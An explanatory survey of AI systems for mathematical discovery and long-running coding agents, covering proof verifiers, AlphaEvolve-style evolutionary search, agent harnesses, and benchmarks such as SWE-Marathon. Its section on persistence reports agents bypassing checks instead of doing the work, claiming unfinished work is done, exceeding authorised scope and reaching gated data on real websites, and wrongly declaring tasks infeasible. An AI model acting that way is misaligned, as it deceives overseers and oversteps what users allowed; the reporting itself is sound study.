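DeepSeek left proofs out of R1's training because it had no dependable way to grade them. Ten months after R1's release, *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) described how DeepSeek had trained a verifier to grade them. Experts scored a sample of proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (sound, with minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fundamentally flawed). If the experts gave a proof a score of s and the verifier predicted s′, the verifier received a reward of 1 − |s′ − s|.

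The verifier could earn this reward by giving a bad proof the correct low score while citing faults that did not exist. Shao and colleagues trained a second grader to check whether the reported faults were real, and multiplied the reward by its rating. The average rating of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the proof scores.

They then trained a model to write proofs that the verifier would score highly. Before this training, the model tended to declare its own proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws, so they also made it grade its own work. Apart from a check on the layout, the reward is 0.76 × (proof score) + 0.24 × (quality of the self-assessment). A worthless proof gets 0.24 if the model accurately explains what is wrong with it, and 0 if the model calls it perfect. A complete proof with an accurate assessment gets 1.

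On the hardest problems, the system writes 64 proofs and its verifier checks each one 64 times. The system keeps the 64 best proofs, pairs each with eight of the verifier's reports, and writes a new proof for every pair. It repeats this for up to 16 rounds, or until a proof passes all 64 checks. The system solved five of the six 2025 olympiad problems and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate contest in which the best human score was 90. Mathematical experts graded these proofs, so the results do not depend on the system's own verifier.

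### Why false positives multiply on open problems

False positives, which are wrong solutions that the verifier accepts, do more damage when the model is rarely right. Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of correct proofs and 1% of wrong ones. If 100 out of 1,000 proofs are correct, it accepts about 90 correct proofs and 9 wrong ones, so 91% of the proofs it accepts are correct. If only one of the 1,000 is correct, it accepts about ten wrong proofs and probably the correct one, so only about 8% of the proofs it accepts are correct. A verifier that looks dependable on competition problems can therefore accept mostly wrong proofs on open problems, where the model is right much less often.

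Repeated checks help if the verifier's mistakes are random. If the mistakes were fully independent, requiring a proof to pass five checks would eliminate nearly all the wrong proofs and keep 59% of the correct ones. But a verifier that misses a subtle flaw once may well miss it again. If two of the 999 wrong proofs contain flaws that the verifier always misses, they will outnumber the correct proof however many times it checks them.

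Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem on a large scale in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*. In December 2025 they ran Aletheia, a Google DeepMind research agent with a built-in verifier, on 700 Erdős problems that a public database listed as open. The verifier passed 212 responses. Human mathematicians reached a definite verdict on 200 of them and found 137 (68.5%) fundamentally flawed.

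*QED* (2026) reports a much better record for an open-source system that keeps the prover and the verifier separate, so that the verifier doesn't adopt the prover's reasoning. On research problems proposed by experts, its verifier accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and the experts agreed with all 17. The sample is small, however. If 16% of the proofs the verifier accepts were wrong in the long run, all 17 would still be correct about one time in twenty. The two systems also used different models on different problems, so the figures can't show which verifier is better.

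Of Aletheia's 63 technically correct responses, 50 answered a reading of the question that Erdős had not intended, often one with a trivial solution. The other 13 addressed the intended problem, but for eight of those a solution already existed in the literature. Feng and colleagues found searching for existing solutions harder than checking the proofs, and Lean could not have done that search for them. They had counted as many as nine new solutions, but only five remained after they finished searching the literature and consulting outside experts.

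## Improving a candidate step by step against a score

In some open problems, the goal is an object that can keep being improved, such as a program that could run faster or a packing that could be denser. A computer can score every attempt, even a poor one, so a system can keep the promising attempts and have a model improve them. Researchers call this *evolutionary search* because it resembles breeding from the fitter members of a population.

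### The loop

The best-known system of this kind is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in May 2025. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe its main loop:

1. The software picks a program from a store of earlier programs. This is the parent. It also picks a few others as inspiration.
2. It builds a prompt from these programs, their scores and the user's instructions.
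3. A language model proposes a change to the parent, usually as passages of code to replace.
4. The software applies the change and runs the new program.
5. A scoring function gives the new program one or more numbers.
6. The software adds the program and its scores to the store and returns to step 1.

The user has to supply the scoring function and a starting program. The starting program must run, but it can be as crude as a function that always returns the same number.

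The scoring function can take a lot of work to develop. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports that setting up a run took at most a few hours on average for mathematical problems, which come with exact definitions. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, reports that subject experts spent many months discovering unstated constraints and finding scores that led to valid solutions.

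### Four circles in a square

Suppose the task is to place four circles in a square with sides of length 1 so that their radii add up to as much as possible. The score is the sum of the radii, or zero if a circle overlaps another or crosses the edge. The starting program puts four equal circles in a row, each with a radius of 0.125, and scores 0.5. A run might then go like this:

- **Round 1.** The model changes the row to a two-by-two grid. Each radius is now 0.25, and the score is 1.
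- **Round 2.** Starting from the grid, the model enlarges two diagonally opposite circles to 0.29, shrinks the other two to 0.20, and pushes each circle into its corner. The score falls to 0.98, but the software stores the program anyway.
- **Round 3.** The software picks the 0.98 program as the parent. The model replaces the fixed radii with a loop that enlarges the two big circles until they touch each other, then the two small ones until they touch the big ones. The radii come out at about 0.2929 and 0.2105, and the score is 1.0068.

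A store that kept only the best program would have dropped the 0.98 layout and gone on adjusting the grid. AlphaEvolve's store therefore combines two older techniques for keeping variety. In an island model, several populations develop separately and only occasionally exchange programs. MAP-Elites sorts programs by some trait and keeps the best of each kind. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) gives program length as an example. Sorting by length lets a short program survive even if a longer one scores higher.

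The program in round 3 searches for the answer instead of stating it. Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve this way for most of their problems. A call to a language model is slow and expensive, but the search program it writes can test millions of arrangements within a time limit of, say, 100 seconds. Each new program starts from the best arrangement so far and is scored on the best one it finds. As a run progresses, the top-scoring programs tend to shift from ones that make large changes to ones that make fine adjustments.

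### From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve grew out of FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system from 2023. According to *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026), FunSearch produced one of the first language-model-driven results on open problems. It constructed record-size cap sets, which are sets of points in a many-dimensional grid with no three in a line, and found better rules for packing items into containers.

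FunSearch changed a single function of 10 to 20 lines, used millions of model responses per problem, and gained nothing from larger models. AlphaEvolve can change hundreds of lines across a whole file, needs only thousands of responses, and does better with stronger models. The original version of AlphaEvolve used Gemini 2.0 Flash for many quick suggestions and Gemini 2.0 Pro for occasional better ones.

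AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of real or complex numbers with 48 multiplications of individual numbers. The school method takes 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying his method at two levels brings the 4 × 4 case down to 49. Methods with fewer than 49 existed before AlphaEvolve's, but they either worked only in arithmetic modulo 2 or could not be applied recursively to larger matrices. AlphaEvolve's method takes about n²·⁷⁹ operations when applied recursively to very large n × n matrices, compared with n²·⁸¹ for Strassen's, though other methods need even fewer.

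AlphaEvolve improved the records for 14 matrix sizes. The matrix runs started from a standard numerical optimiser, and 15 successive changes to it produced the version behind the published example. The number of multiplications is a whole number that rarely falls, so it is a poor guide on its own. Novikov and colleagues therefore also scored the share of random starts that reached the lowest number, so that smaller improvements also counted.

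### Data centres and chips

Google's data centres assign jobs to machines with limited processing capacity and memory. If a machine runs out of one, whatever remains of the other goes to waste. AlphaEvolve wrote a rule for ranking the machines that could take a new job. If the job needs a fraction c of a machine's free processing capacity and a fraction m of its free memory, the machine's score is

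−(c + m + m/c + c/m).

A machine scores −3 if the job would take half of its free processing capacity and half of its free memory. A machine scores −5.8 if the job would take half of its free processing capacity but only a tenth of its free memory, so the scheduler prefers the first machine. The rule beat the existing one in a simulator and on recent workloads that the search had not used. After Google deployed it, measurements showed that it recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide.

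AlphaEvolve also worked on a *kernel* (a small program that does heavy arithmetic on a chip) used to train Google's Gemini models. It found a better rule for dividing large matrix multiplications into blocks, which made the kernel 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The engineers used half of the examples they collected for the search and the other half to test whether the rule worked more generally. AlphaEvolve removed some unnecessary bits from a circuit for Google's AI chips. Later design tools found the same simplification independently, so this result is weaker evidence that AlphaEvolve finds gains engineers would otherwise miss.

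By May 2026, Google was regularly using AlphaEvolve to design its AI chips, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026). The system had also taken two days to find better rules for deciding which data to keep in fast memory. Similar work had previously taken people months.

### Sixty-seven mathematical problems

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. It improved on the best known result for 23 of them and matched it for 36, as Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports. It fell short on the remaining eight. Some of the problems were already solved, and for those a match was the best possible outcome.

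Most of the improvements were small. In 11 dimensions, for example, AlphaEvolve found a way for 593 equal spheres to touch a central one, one more than the previous record. Gómez-Serrano told Quanta Magazine that an expert might have got any one of the results in a few months. His team got comparable results in a day or two, often outside their own fields.

One of the 67 problems was the olympiad tiling question that the three models in Huang and Yang's pipeline had failed to solve. AlphaEvolve found an optimal arrangement. A search can try to reduce the number of tiles at every step, whereas the pipeline had been trying to repair a proof of a false minimum. However, an arrangement only shows that a certain number of tiles is enough. Proving that fewer won't do requires a separate argument.

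The mathematicians' advice made a large difference. AlphaEvolve could not improve the record for one problem about sets of integers until they showed it code for a known construction. For another problem, they told AlphaEvolve only that a construction of a certain size existed, then reran the search. It immediately found much better constructions than before and eventually reached that size.

In most runs, AlphaEvolve searched for one good object of a fixed size. In a second mode, it had to write a program that worked for every size, and the score was an average over many sizes. The second mode produced a general construction for the finite field Kakeya problem, which asks for the smallest set that contains a line in every direction. Another Google model, Deep Think, proved that the three-dimensional construction was correct, and AlphaProof formalized the proof in Lean. The proofs in four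 and five dimensions needed checking by hand.

### Loosely written scores

A search that tries thousands of programs is likely to find any mistake in the scoring function that raises the score. Georgiev and colleagues ran into this on the first problem they attempted. Their scoring function estimated integrals by evaluating each function at a limited number of points. AlphaEvolve always ended up proposing highly irregular functions, for which the estimates were badly wrong and the scores impossibly high. For similar problems the team later allowed only step functions with fixed step widths, whose integrals are easy to calculate exactly.

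Tao describes another case in a blog post reproduced in *math discovery at scale*. The task was to find a polygon in which every vertex has four other vertices at the same distance from it. The first version of the checker accepted distances that were only approximately equal. Vertices packed closely together can pass such a test without solving the problem, because all the distances between them are nearly zero.

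Even a tiny tolerance can matter when records are close. In the 26-circle version of the circle problem, AlphaEvolve first reached a total of 2.635862. Several later systems reached 2.635982 or 2.635983. A checker that let circles overlap by a millionth could create a difference of that size without any better packing. Exact arithmetic prevents this but takes longer, so the system can try fewer candidates.

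A score can also measure the wrong thing even when it contains no errors. In one experiment described below, a search improved a program that removes noise from data on gene activity in single cells. The biologist Eric Sun, who reviewed the result, cautioned that better scores on such tasks may not lead to new biological insights.

### Training the model during the run

In AlphaEvolve, the store changes but the language model's internal settings stay fixed, so the model benefits from earlier attempts only when the software puts them in its prompt. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) introduced TTT-Discover, which also trains the model on its own attempts at the problem during the run.

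Each run has 50 rounds. In each round, the software picks eight earlier solutions, favouring those that have led to high scores, with a bonus for ones it has rarely tried. The model makes 64 attempts to improve each solution. The software then scores all 512 attempts and adjusts the model so that the best become more likely.

Ordinary reinforcement learning aims for a good average, but a discovery needs only one exceptional result. TTT-Discover therefore gives an attempt with score R the weight

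w = e^(βR) / (average of e^(βR) over the attempts from the same starting solution),

and training makes an attempt more likely if w is above 1 and less likely if it is below 1. (A further term keeps the model from drifting too far from its original state.) The larger β is, the more the top score dominates.

Suppose four attempts score 0, 0.8, 0.8 and 1. The formula DeepSeek used for R1-Zero gives them −1.69, +0.39, +0.39 and +0.91, so training reinforces the two attempts that scored 0.8 as well as the best one. With β = 10, the corresponding values of w − 1 are about −1.00, −0.57, −0.57 and +2.15, so training reinforces only the best. TTT-Discover adjusts β during the run because a constant value worked less well.

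For TTT-Discover, Yuksekgonul and colleagues used OpenAI's openly available gpt‑oss‑120b. A run of 25,600 attempts cost about $500. On Erdős's minimum overlap problem, a question about splitting a list of whole numbers into two halves, AlphaEvolve had lowered the best bound from 0.380927, set by humans, to 0.380924. TTT-Discover lowered it to 0.380876, an improvement 16 times as large as AlphaEvolve's. It also wrote programs that would have won two past programming contests, and a kernel that, on one type of chip, ran in less than half the time of the best human entry.

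On other problems, it only matched the best known circle packings, fell short of AlphaEvolve's bound on a problem about functions (0.959 against 0.961, where higher is better), and did not significantly improve on the best human entry in a second kernel competition.

To find out what the training contributed, Yuksekgonul and colleagues switched off parts of the method on the first kernel task. The numbers are running times in microseconds on an H100 chip, for the fastest kernel from each run:

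| | Every attempt starts from scratch | Attempts build on earlier solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Model stays fixed | 5,352 | 2,061 |
| Model trains during the run | 5,274 | 1,203 |

Training made almost no difference when every attempt started from scratch. Building on earlier solutions gave most of the improvement, and adding training to that produced a kernel faster than the best human one, which took 1,371 microseconds. These are single runs on one task, so the size of each effect is uncertain.

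### Comparisons with simpler methods

The kernel results support the idea behind evolutionary search. So does a test by Novikov and colleagues, in which AlphaEvolve did worse on two mathematical tasks when every prompt contained the same starting program. But plain repeated sampling can also work well. On the minimum overlap problem, 25,600 independent attempts with gpt‑oss‑120b produced a bound of 0.380906, which beat AlphaEvolve's record. OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, reached only 0.380965 with the same model and number of attempts. However, OpenEvolve was at a disadvantage because its long prompts left too little room for many of the answers.

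Published comparisons often leave out random search on an equal budget. *Lineage Is Memory* (2026) cites an audit of 27 systems that improve the code or settings of recommendation and ranking software, none of which had been compared with random search in this way. It also cites a study in which the ranking of search strategies could reverse as the budget changed.

A simple loop is sometimes enough. The system in *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) makes one model call per round and keeps only the current best program. It broke ten records on Packomania, an online list of the best known packings, for $28. Its starting program tried many different initial layouts, which may have supplied some of the variety that AlphaEvolve gets by storing many programs.

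*FrugalEvo* (2026) lists other successors. ShinkaEvolve is designed to need fewer attempts, and ThetaEvolve trains the model during the run, as TTT-Discover does. AdaEvolve and EvoX change their search strategy during the run, and CORAL and SwarmResearch coordinate several coding agents. Another open-source system, *CodeEvolve* (2025), matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmark problems. Such comparisons don't separate the effect of the search method from that of the model, since newer systems can use models that did not exist when AlphaEvolve set its records.

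### Problems without a gradual score

Evolutionary search works best when a small improvement in the candidate produces a small improvement in the score. One of the 67 problems was to arrange cylinders so that every pair touches. A score based on the distances between the cylinders worked better and faster than the more obvious count of touching pairs, because the count stays the same as two cylinders move closer together until they touch.

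For many open questions, nobody knows of such a score. Under Crouzeix's conjecture, a certain ratio, calculated from a matrix and a polynomial, can never exceed 2. AlphaEvolve searched for a ratio above 2, which would have disproved the conjecture, and found none. The conjecture may be true, or the search may have missed a rare counterexample. Even if the conjecture is true, searching for larger ratios cannot prove it.

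A search for a proof has the opposite difficulty, because Lean gives every unfinished proof a score of zero and the software can't use the scores to choose between parents. Training during the run doesn't help either, because equal scores give every attempt a weight w of 1. For this reason, Yuksekgonul and colleagues limit their method to problems with continuous scores.

Rewarding partial progress instead is difficult, because scoring an unfinished proof well requires knowing which intermediate statements lead towards the full proof. On an open problem, that is usually a large part of what is unknown. If the score simply counted the intermediate statements that Lean has confirmed, a search could raise it by proving easy statements unrelated to the theorem.

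## Keeping one agent at work for hours or days

In evolutionary search, software outside the model decides which candidate to work on next and which ones to keep. Larger jobs rarely allow this. Building an application, for example, takes hundreds of different steps, and no single score shows whether a given step was good. Developers therefore leave the planning to the agent, which also does the work and decides when to stop. To keep the agent working for days, the harness has to handle a context window that fills up, sessions that start without memory, and models that stop too early.

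### Rereading and summarising

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works in a loop. It plans, edits the code, runs tools such as tests, reads the results, repairs what failed, updates its notes and starts again (Choi, 2026, *Run long horizon tasks with Codex*). Every round adds text to the context, including the files the agent opened and the error messages it received.

The harness has to send this whole record again on every call. Suppose each step adds 1,000 tokens. After 100 steps the context holds 100,000 tokens, but the model has read about five million in total (1,000 + 2,000 + … + 100,000). *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured this on a benchmark of very long programming tasks. Over 1,300 runs, the models read 36.3 billion tokens and wrote 193 million, so their own text made up about 0.5% of the total. Most of the tokens an agent uses are therefore reread text, and providers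 usually charge less for text they have recently processed. The token count also depends heavily on the harness. GPT‑5.5 used a median of 0.4 million tokens per run in one harness and 4.8 million in another.

When the context window is nearly full, many harnesses use *compaction*. The model summarises the earlier part of the session, and the harness replaces that part with the summary. OpenAI used this technique in GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max, a model for day-long coding sessions (The Decoder, November 2025).

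A summary has to leave things out, and the model writing it can't know which details will matter later. A note such as "Tried the other database driver, did not help" omits the error message that might have explained a failure ten hours later. In SWE-Marathon, one harness summarised the context in 71 runs, and none of them passed, compared with 8.9% of its other runs. At the 8.9% rate, about six of the 71 would have passed. But only the longest runs need a summary, and many of those were probably going badly already, so the comparison doesn't show that summarising caused the failures.

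It also helps to put less text into the window. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes an Anthropic project in which Claude agents wrote a compiler, a program that translates C code into machine instructions. Carlini's test software printed at most a few lines and saved the rest to a log file. Each error appeared on one line with its cause, so the agent could find it with a text search. OpenAI at first gave Codex all its instructions in one big file, which worked badly, partly because the file took up space on every call. Its engineers now keep the knowledge in separate documents and give the agent a short guide to them.

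### Notes and saved versions

Carlini's harness started a new session whenever the previous one ended. Claude could spend a long time in each new session working out where the project stood, so the instructions required it to keep progress files and update them often. When stuck on a bug, Claude often kept a running list of failed approaches, which saved it from trying them again in a later session.

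Choi prepared four files for a long Codex run. The first set out the goals, the limits and what would count as finished. The second divided the work into milestones, each with its own checks and small enough to complete in one pass through the loop. It also recorded design decisions, so that the agent would not keep switching between two designs. The third gave working rules, such as repairing a failed check before moving on. The fourth was a log of progress and known faults, which also let Choi leave for hours and then catch up on what had happened.

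Notes can be wrong, and if an agent records an untested repair as complete, every later session starts with that mistake. Version control gives software projects a second form of memory by saving snapshots of the code that a person or an agent can return to. *Running a Codex Agent for 42h*, by jhneves, describes a 42-hour migration of an existing application. The main phase had 18 such checkpoints, and the application had to be fit for release at each one. If a change turns out badly in hour 30 of a run like this, the agent can go back to the last working version instead of untangling a day of edits.

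### Deciding when the work is finished

Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, reports in *Expanding our long-running agents research preview* that leading models often lose track of what they are doing or stop before a task is finished. Carlini dealt with early stopping by running the agent in an endless loop, although one session accidentally ended the loop by shutting down the program that ran it. An endless loop keeps the agent working but doesn't check whether the work is right.

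Tests can keep an agent on the right problem, but only for what they check. Carlini spent most of the effort on the agents' environment, including the tests, and warns that Claude will solve the wrong problem if a test is faulty. Late in the project, new features often broke old ones, so Carlini added an automatic check on every change. Because a model has no sense of passing time, agents could spend hours running the full set of tests. A fast option ran a random 1% or 10% of them. Each agent got the same sample every time, so a new failure pointed to a change in the code. Different agents got different samples, so that together they covered the full set.

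A second model with a fresh context can look for faults that the tests miss. Cursor has several agents check one another's work, and the 42-hour migration used separate agents to review code and guard the overall design. In a SWE-Marathon task to build a chat application like Slack, one submission passed all the tests of its internal workings, but another agent opened it in a browser and found that users could not get past the registration window. Such reviewers have the same weaknesses as other model judges.

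Cursor's long-running agents also propose a plan and wait for a person to approve it before they start work, because a slightly wrong assumption can lead to an entirely wrong result when nobody corrects it along the way.

### How errors add up

Suppose a job has n steps, each step goes wrong with probability e, and a single error ruins the result. The job succeeds with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ.

With 100 steps and an error rate of 1%, this is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the agent catches and repairs a share c of its errors, the probability becomes

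(1 − e(1 − c))ⁿ.

If each step has a 1% chance of error and checks repair nine errors in ten, each step leaves a lasting error 0.1% of the time, and a 100-step job succeeds with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. A 1,000-step job then has the same 37% chance of success as a 100-step job without checks, so the checks make jobs ten times as long feasible at the same reliability.

This calculation assumes that repairs never introduce new errors, but Carlini's agents often broke working code while fixing something else. If one repair in five introduces a new error that nobody notices, each step has a 0.28% chance of leaving a lasting error, and the chance of success over 100 steps falls from 90% to about 76%.

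It also treats errors as independent, although one misunderstanding can affect every step. If the agent misreads the specification in one job out of five and writes tests that match its misreading, those jobs will fail even though the tests pass. Even perfect checking of the individual steps could not raise the success rate above 80%. Tests are also much better at catching crashes than poor design, which may cause no failure until much of the program depends on it.

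In other ways the arithmetic is too pessimistic. Most programs remain useful with a few bugs, and later work often exposes an earlier mistake in time to correct it. The arithmetic shows why checks matter so much during a long run, but it can't predict how often a particular agent will succeed.

### Software runs that lasted for days

OpenAI, Anthropic and Cursor have each published examples of long runs. All three sell such tools.

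| Run | Duration | Tokens | Code produced | Human part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design tool, Choi | about 25 hours | about 13 million | about 30,000 lines | wrote the specification and working rules |
| C compiler, Carlini | two weeks, 16 agents | 2 billion read, 140 million written | 100,000 lines | built and revised the tests |
| Customer's project, Cursor | 52 hours | not given | 151,000 lines | set the task and received the result |

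Choi's run started from an empty project and used GPT‑5.3‑Codex at a very high reasoning setting. It produced a drawing program that lets several people edit a page at once, leave comments and go back to earlier versions. Choi calls the result real and testable but "not perfect or production-ready".

The compiler took nearly 2,000 sessions with Claude Opus 4.6 and cost just under $20,000. It can build a working core of the Linux operating system for three processor families, and it passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. But the code it generates runs less efficiently than code from GCC, a standard free compiler, even with GCC's optimisations switched off. It also still has to call GCC for one part of starting Linux on ordinary PC processors, because its own output for that part is about twice the permitted size. Carlini tried hard to remove such limitations but did not fully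 succeed.

The agents worked without active supervision, but Carlini watched for their mistakes and designed new tests in response. A C compiler also suits this approach unusually well, because the language has an exact definition, good test suites already exist, and GCC provides correct output to compare against. Few business applications have any of these. Willison (2026) reports that Chris Lattner, who created the compiler framework LLVM, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. Lattner thinks that AI automates the writing of code, which makes design and stewardship more important.

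Cursor's customers ran agents for 25 hours to restructure a login and permissions system, 30 hours to turn a web application into a mobile one, and 36 hours to build a chat platform. The engineer behind the 52-hour run had expected the project to take three months and reports that it took a couple of days. According to Cursor, its long-running agents submit much larger sets of changes than its other agents, and developers accept them at a similar rate. Acceptance is a useful sign of quality, but a developer may miss faults in 151,000 lines, and customers may have used these agents only for work that suited them. Fortune (2026) reported that Cursor had earlier built a web browser with a team of hundreds of agents.

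These accounts show that runs of this length can produce working software. They can't show how often, because companies choose which runs to publish.

### SWE-Marathon

SWE-Marathon reports how often agents succeed at 20 tasks, which include rewriting the server-management system Kubernetes in another programming language, building a spreadsheet application, training a small language model to follow instructions better, and writing a C compiler. Desai and colleagues estimate that an expert would need 40 to 400 hours for each task, while the agents get two to ten hours.

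For most tasks, the agent can run a set of visible tests as it works, but it is graded on stricter hidden tests. Each task has a solution written by people, so it is known to be possible. In one task, the agent has to extend a program that runs WebAssembly, a compact code format for web browsers, and the result must pass all 31,767 test cases. By that standard, a compiler that passed 99% of its tests, as Carlini's did on most suites, would fail.

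Desai and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model and harness, with five attempts at each task, for 1,300 runs in all. No combination passed more than 30% of its runs. The models included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT‑5.5, which newer models have since overtaken.

To find out why runs failed, they had GPT‑5.5 read the records of failures from ten of the tasks and classify the 526 that it could attribute to the agent:

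| Main cause | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| The submitted code did not work | 41.6% |
| The agent ran out of time | 31.4% |
| The agent tried to pass without doing the intended work | 15.4% |
| The agent stopped too early | 7.6% |
| The agent checked its own work poorly | 4.0% |

Of the 526 failures, 524 showed some sign of poor checking, although the last figure makes it look rare. Better testing could plausibly have exposed the faults before the agent submitted the code. In the error model, this would raise c, but the agent would still have to be able to repair the faults it found.

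Some of the runs that hit the time limit might have passed with more time, especially since the agents didn't know the limit. But runs that used more tokens didn't pass more often. When Desai and colleagues ranked the runs within each task by tokens used, the lowest fifth passed 11.3% of the time and the highest fifth 8.3%. Some of the extra tokens went to repetition, and one agent made the same tool call 877 times in a row. In Anthropic's Claude Code harness, the pass rate fell from 41.9% to 3.2% as the longest series of identical calls grew. Repetition may be more a symptom of failure than a cause, since an agent may repeat itself because it is already stuck, but a harness can still detect it automatically and restart the agent.

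A newer benchmark, *SWEeper-Bench* (2026), tests how well agents find bugs in interactive software, with a limit of eight hours per task. The best of 15 agents, Grok 4.6 in Cursor's harness, passed 59.0% of the tasks and took 12 minutes on average. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Flash passed 57.5% and took 102 minutes, but it cost $0.76 per task, compared with $6.41 for Grok. A long running time can therefore reflect a slow or cheap model as much as a hard problem. Nearly all the failures came from missing the bug, and agents seldom damaged features that already worked.

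### The same model in two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games without instructions. The player has to experiment to find out what each action does and what the goal is, so remembering earlier discoveries matters a great deal. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, describes its two harnesses in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The other, called a provider adapter, also preserves the model's reasoning between calls and compacts the record when it grows long.

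Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that OpenAI's GPT‑6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter. It scored 70.3% with the standard harness, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

ARC Prize published a more detailed comparison for the earlier GPT‑6 Astra. Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts, and the dollar amounts are the cost of the whole test:

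| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

More reasoning raised the score by 24 percentage points with the standard harness but made almost no difference with the adapter, because the model was already solving nearly everything. The adapter was also cheaper at every setting. ARC Prize found that higher reasoning effort lowered the cost because the model finished the games in fewer actions. The adapter may save money in the same way, since a model that has lost its earlier reasoning has to work out parts of the game again.

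OpenAI saw a similar effect with an older model, GPT‑5.6 Sol. According to *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the model's score tripled when OpenAI kept its reasoning between calls and switched on compaction. It completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first with the official harness.

Both comparisons change the two settings together, so they don't show how much each contributes. The gain may also be smaller in software projects, where code and notes already record much of what the agent has done. Still, the same model's scores differed by 30 points, so a low score can result from a harness that discards useful information.

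### When persistence goes wrong

The remedies for early stopping push an agent to continue until it meets its goal. This can backfire if the agent can't meet the goal honestly, or if it can satisfy the checks without doing the work.

The mildest problem is that the agent reports unfinished work as done. Carlini warns that it is easy to see tests pass and assume the job is complete, which is rarely true, and worries about programmers releasing software they have never checked themselves. In research, an agent may also overstate its results, and there is often no test to check its report against.

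Some agents try to get the score without doing the task, and long runs give them more time to look for ways to do so. In 13.8% of the SWE-Marathon runs, the agent took at least one step toward this, and in 10.2% it submitted work containing a clear attempt to get around the checks. The benchmark's defences stopped all 132 of these submissions. The true rate may be higher, because the audit could find only attempts that left a trace.

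The rate varied greatly between models. GPT‑5.5 submitted such work in 26% of its runs, and Claude Opus 4.7 in 0.5%. The harness seems to matter too. Attempts to bypass the task made up 24% of GPT‑5.5's classified failures in OpenAI's own harness and 57% in Terminus 2, an open-source harness.

An agent can also work around a restriction when it should stop. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described unintended actions Claude had taken on real websites, some run by American government agencies. Claude had, for example, submitted a sensitive form and reached data that was supposed to require payment or an access code. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. The cases described in detail arose in ordinary tasks such as searching the web, analysing scientific data and filling in forms, according to a Korean summary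 of the report on the PyTorchKR forum. Most were what Anthropic calls persistence, in which the model gets around an obstacle that keeps it from completing the task as given.

Anthropic turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it had confirmed its security and monitoring measures. It thinks clearer instructions about which systems and actions were allowed might have prevented some of the cases. But users give agents ambiguous tasks every day, so the company also relies on training and automatic filters.

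OpenAI built a test of whether a model will exceed its authorised scope when a task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT‑5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without the safeguards used in its products, and GPT‑6 Astra in none. However, a model that stays within its scope can still give up too soon. Desai and colleagues found that agents often failed SWE-Marathon tasks after declaring them infeasible, although every task has a known solution.

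## Thousands of agents on one problem

A single agent can follow only one approach at a time, and if it gives up too soon, the work stops. Developers can instead put many agents on the same problem and let them exchange results. In September 2026, OpenAI did this with about 10,000 agents, which settled a question about the motion of fluids that had been open for roughly 90 years.

### What a team gains

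Suppose a problem has 20 plausible approaches, only one of which works, and each takes ten hours to test. One agent trying them in turn needs 105 hours on average to find the one that works. Twenty agents, each testing a different approach, need ten hours, though they use up to 200 agent-hours in total.

Repeated sampling also runs attempts in parallel, but the copies don't share information. If each of the twenty agents picked an approach at random, there would be a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) that none of them picked the right one. Copies of the same model may do worse, because they are likely to favour the same obvious ideas. A team can avoid this by assigning different approaches to its agents.

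A team can also divide up a proof. Long proofs usually rest on *lemmas*, which are smaller statements proved along the way. If a proof needs ten lemmas and an agent succeeds in a fifth of its attempts at any one of them, an attempt at the whole proof succeeds about once in ten million times. If the agents prove and check each lemma separately, they need an average of five attempts per lemma, or fifty in all. One agent with good notes could also do this one lemma at a time, but a team can work on all ten at once if work on each can start before the others are proved.

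Finally, agents can check one another's work, like the separate verifiers and reviewers in smaller systems.

### What a team costs

Adding agents speeds up only the work they can do in parallel. If a fifth of a job has to happen in sequence, even 10,000 agents can't finish it more than five times as fast as one.

Agents also have to read what the others write. If each agent in a team of ten sends one message to all the others, the team has 90 messages to read. With 10,000 agents, it has almost 100 million.

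Mistakes also waste more work. If 30 agents spend ten hours building on a false lemma, the team loses 300 agent-hours. Lean can keep false lemmas out of the shared record, but it can't determine whether a true lemma is useful.

Splitting a team into groups keeps most messages and mistakes within each group, but it also keeps good ideas there, so someone has to share them between groups.

### Can a smooth flow break down?

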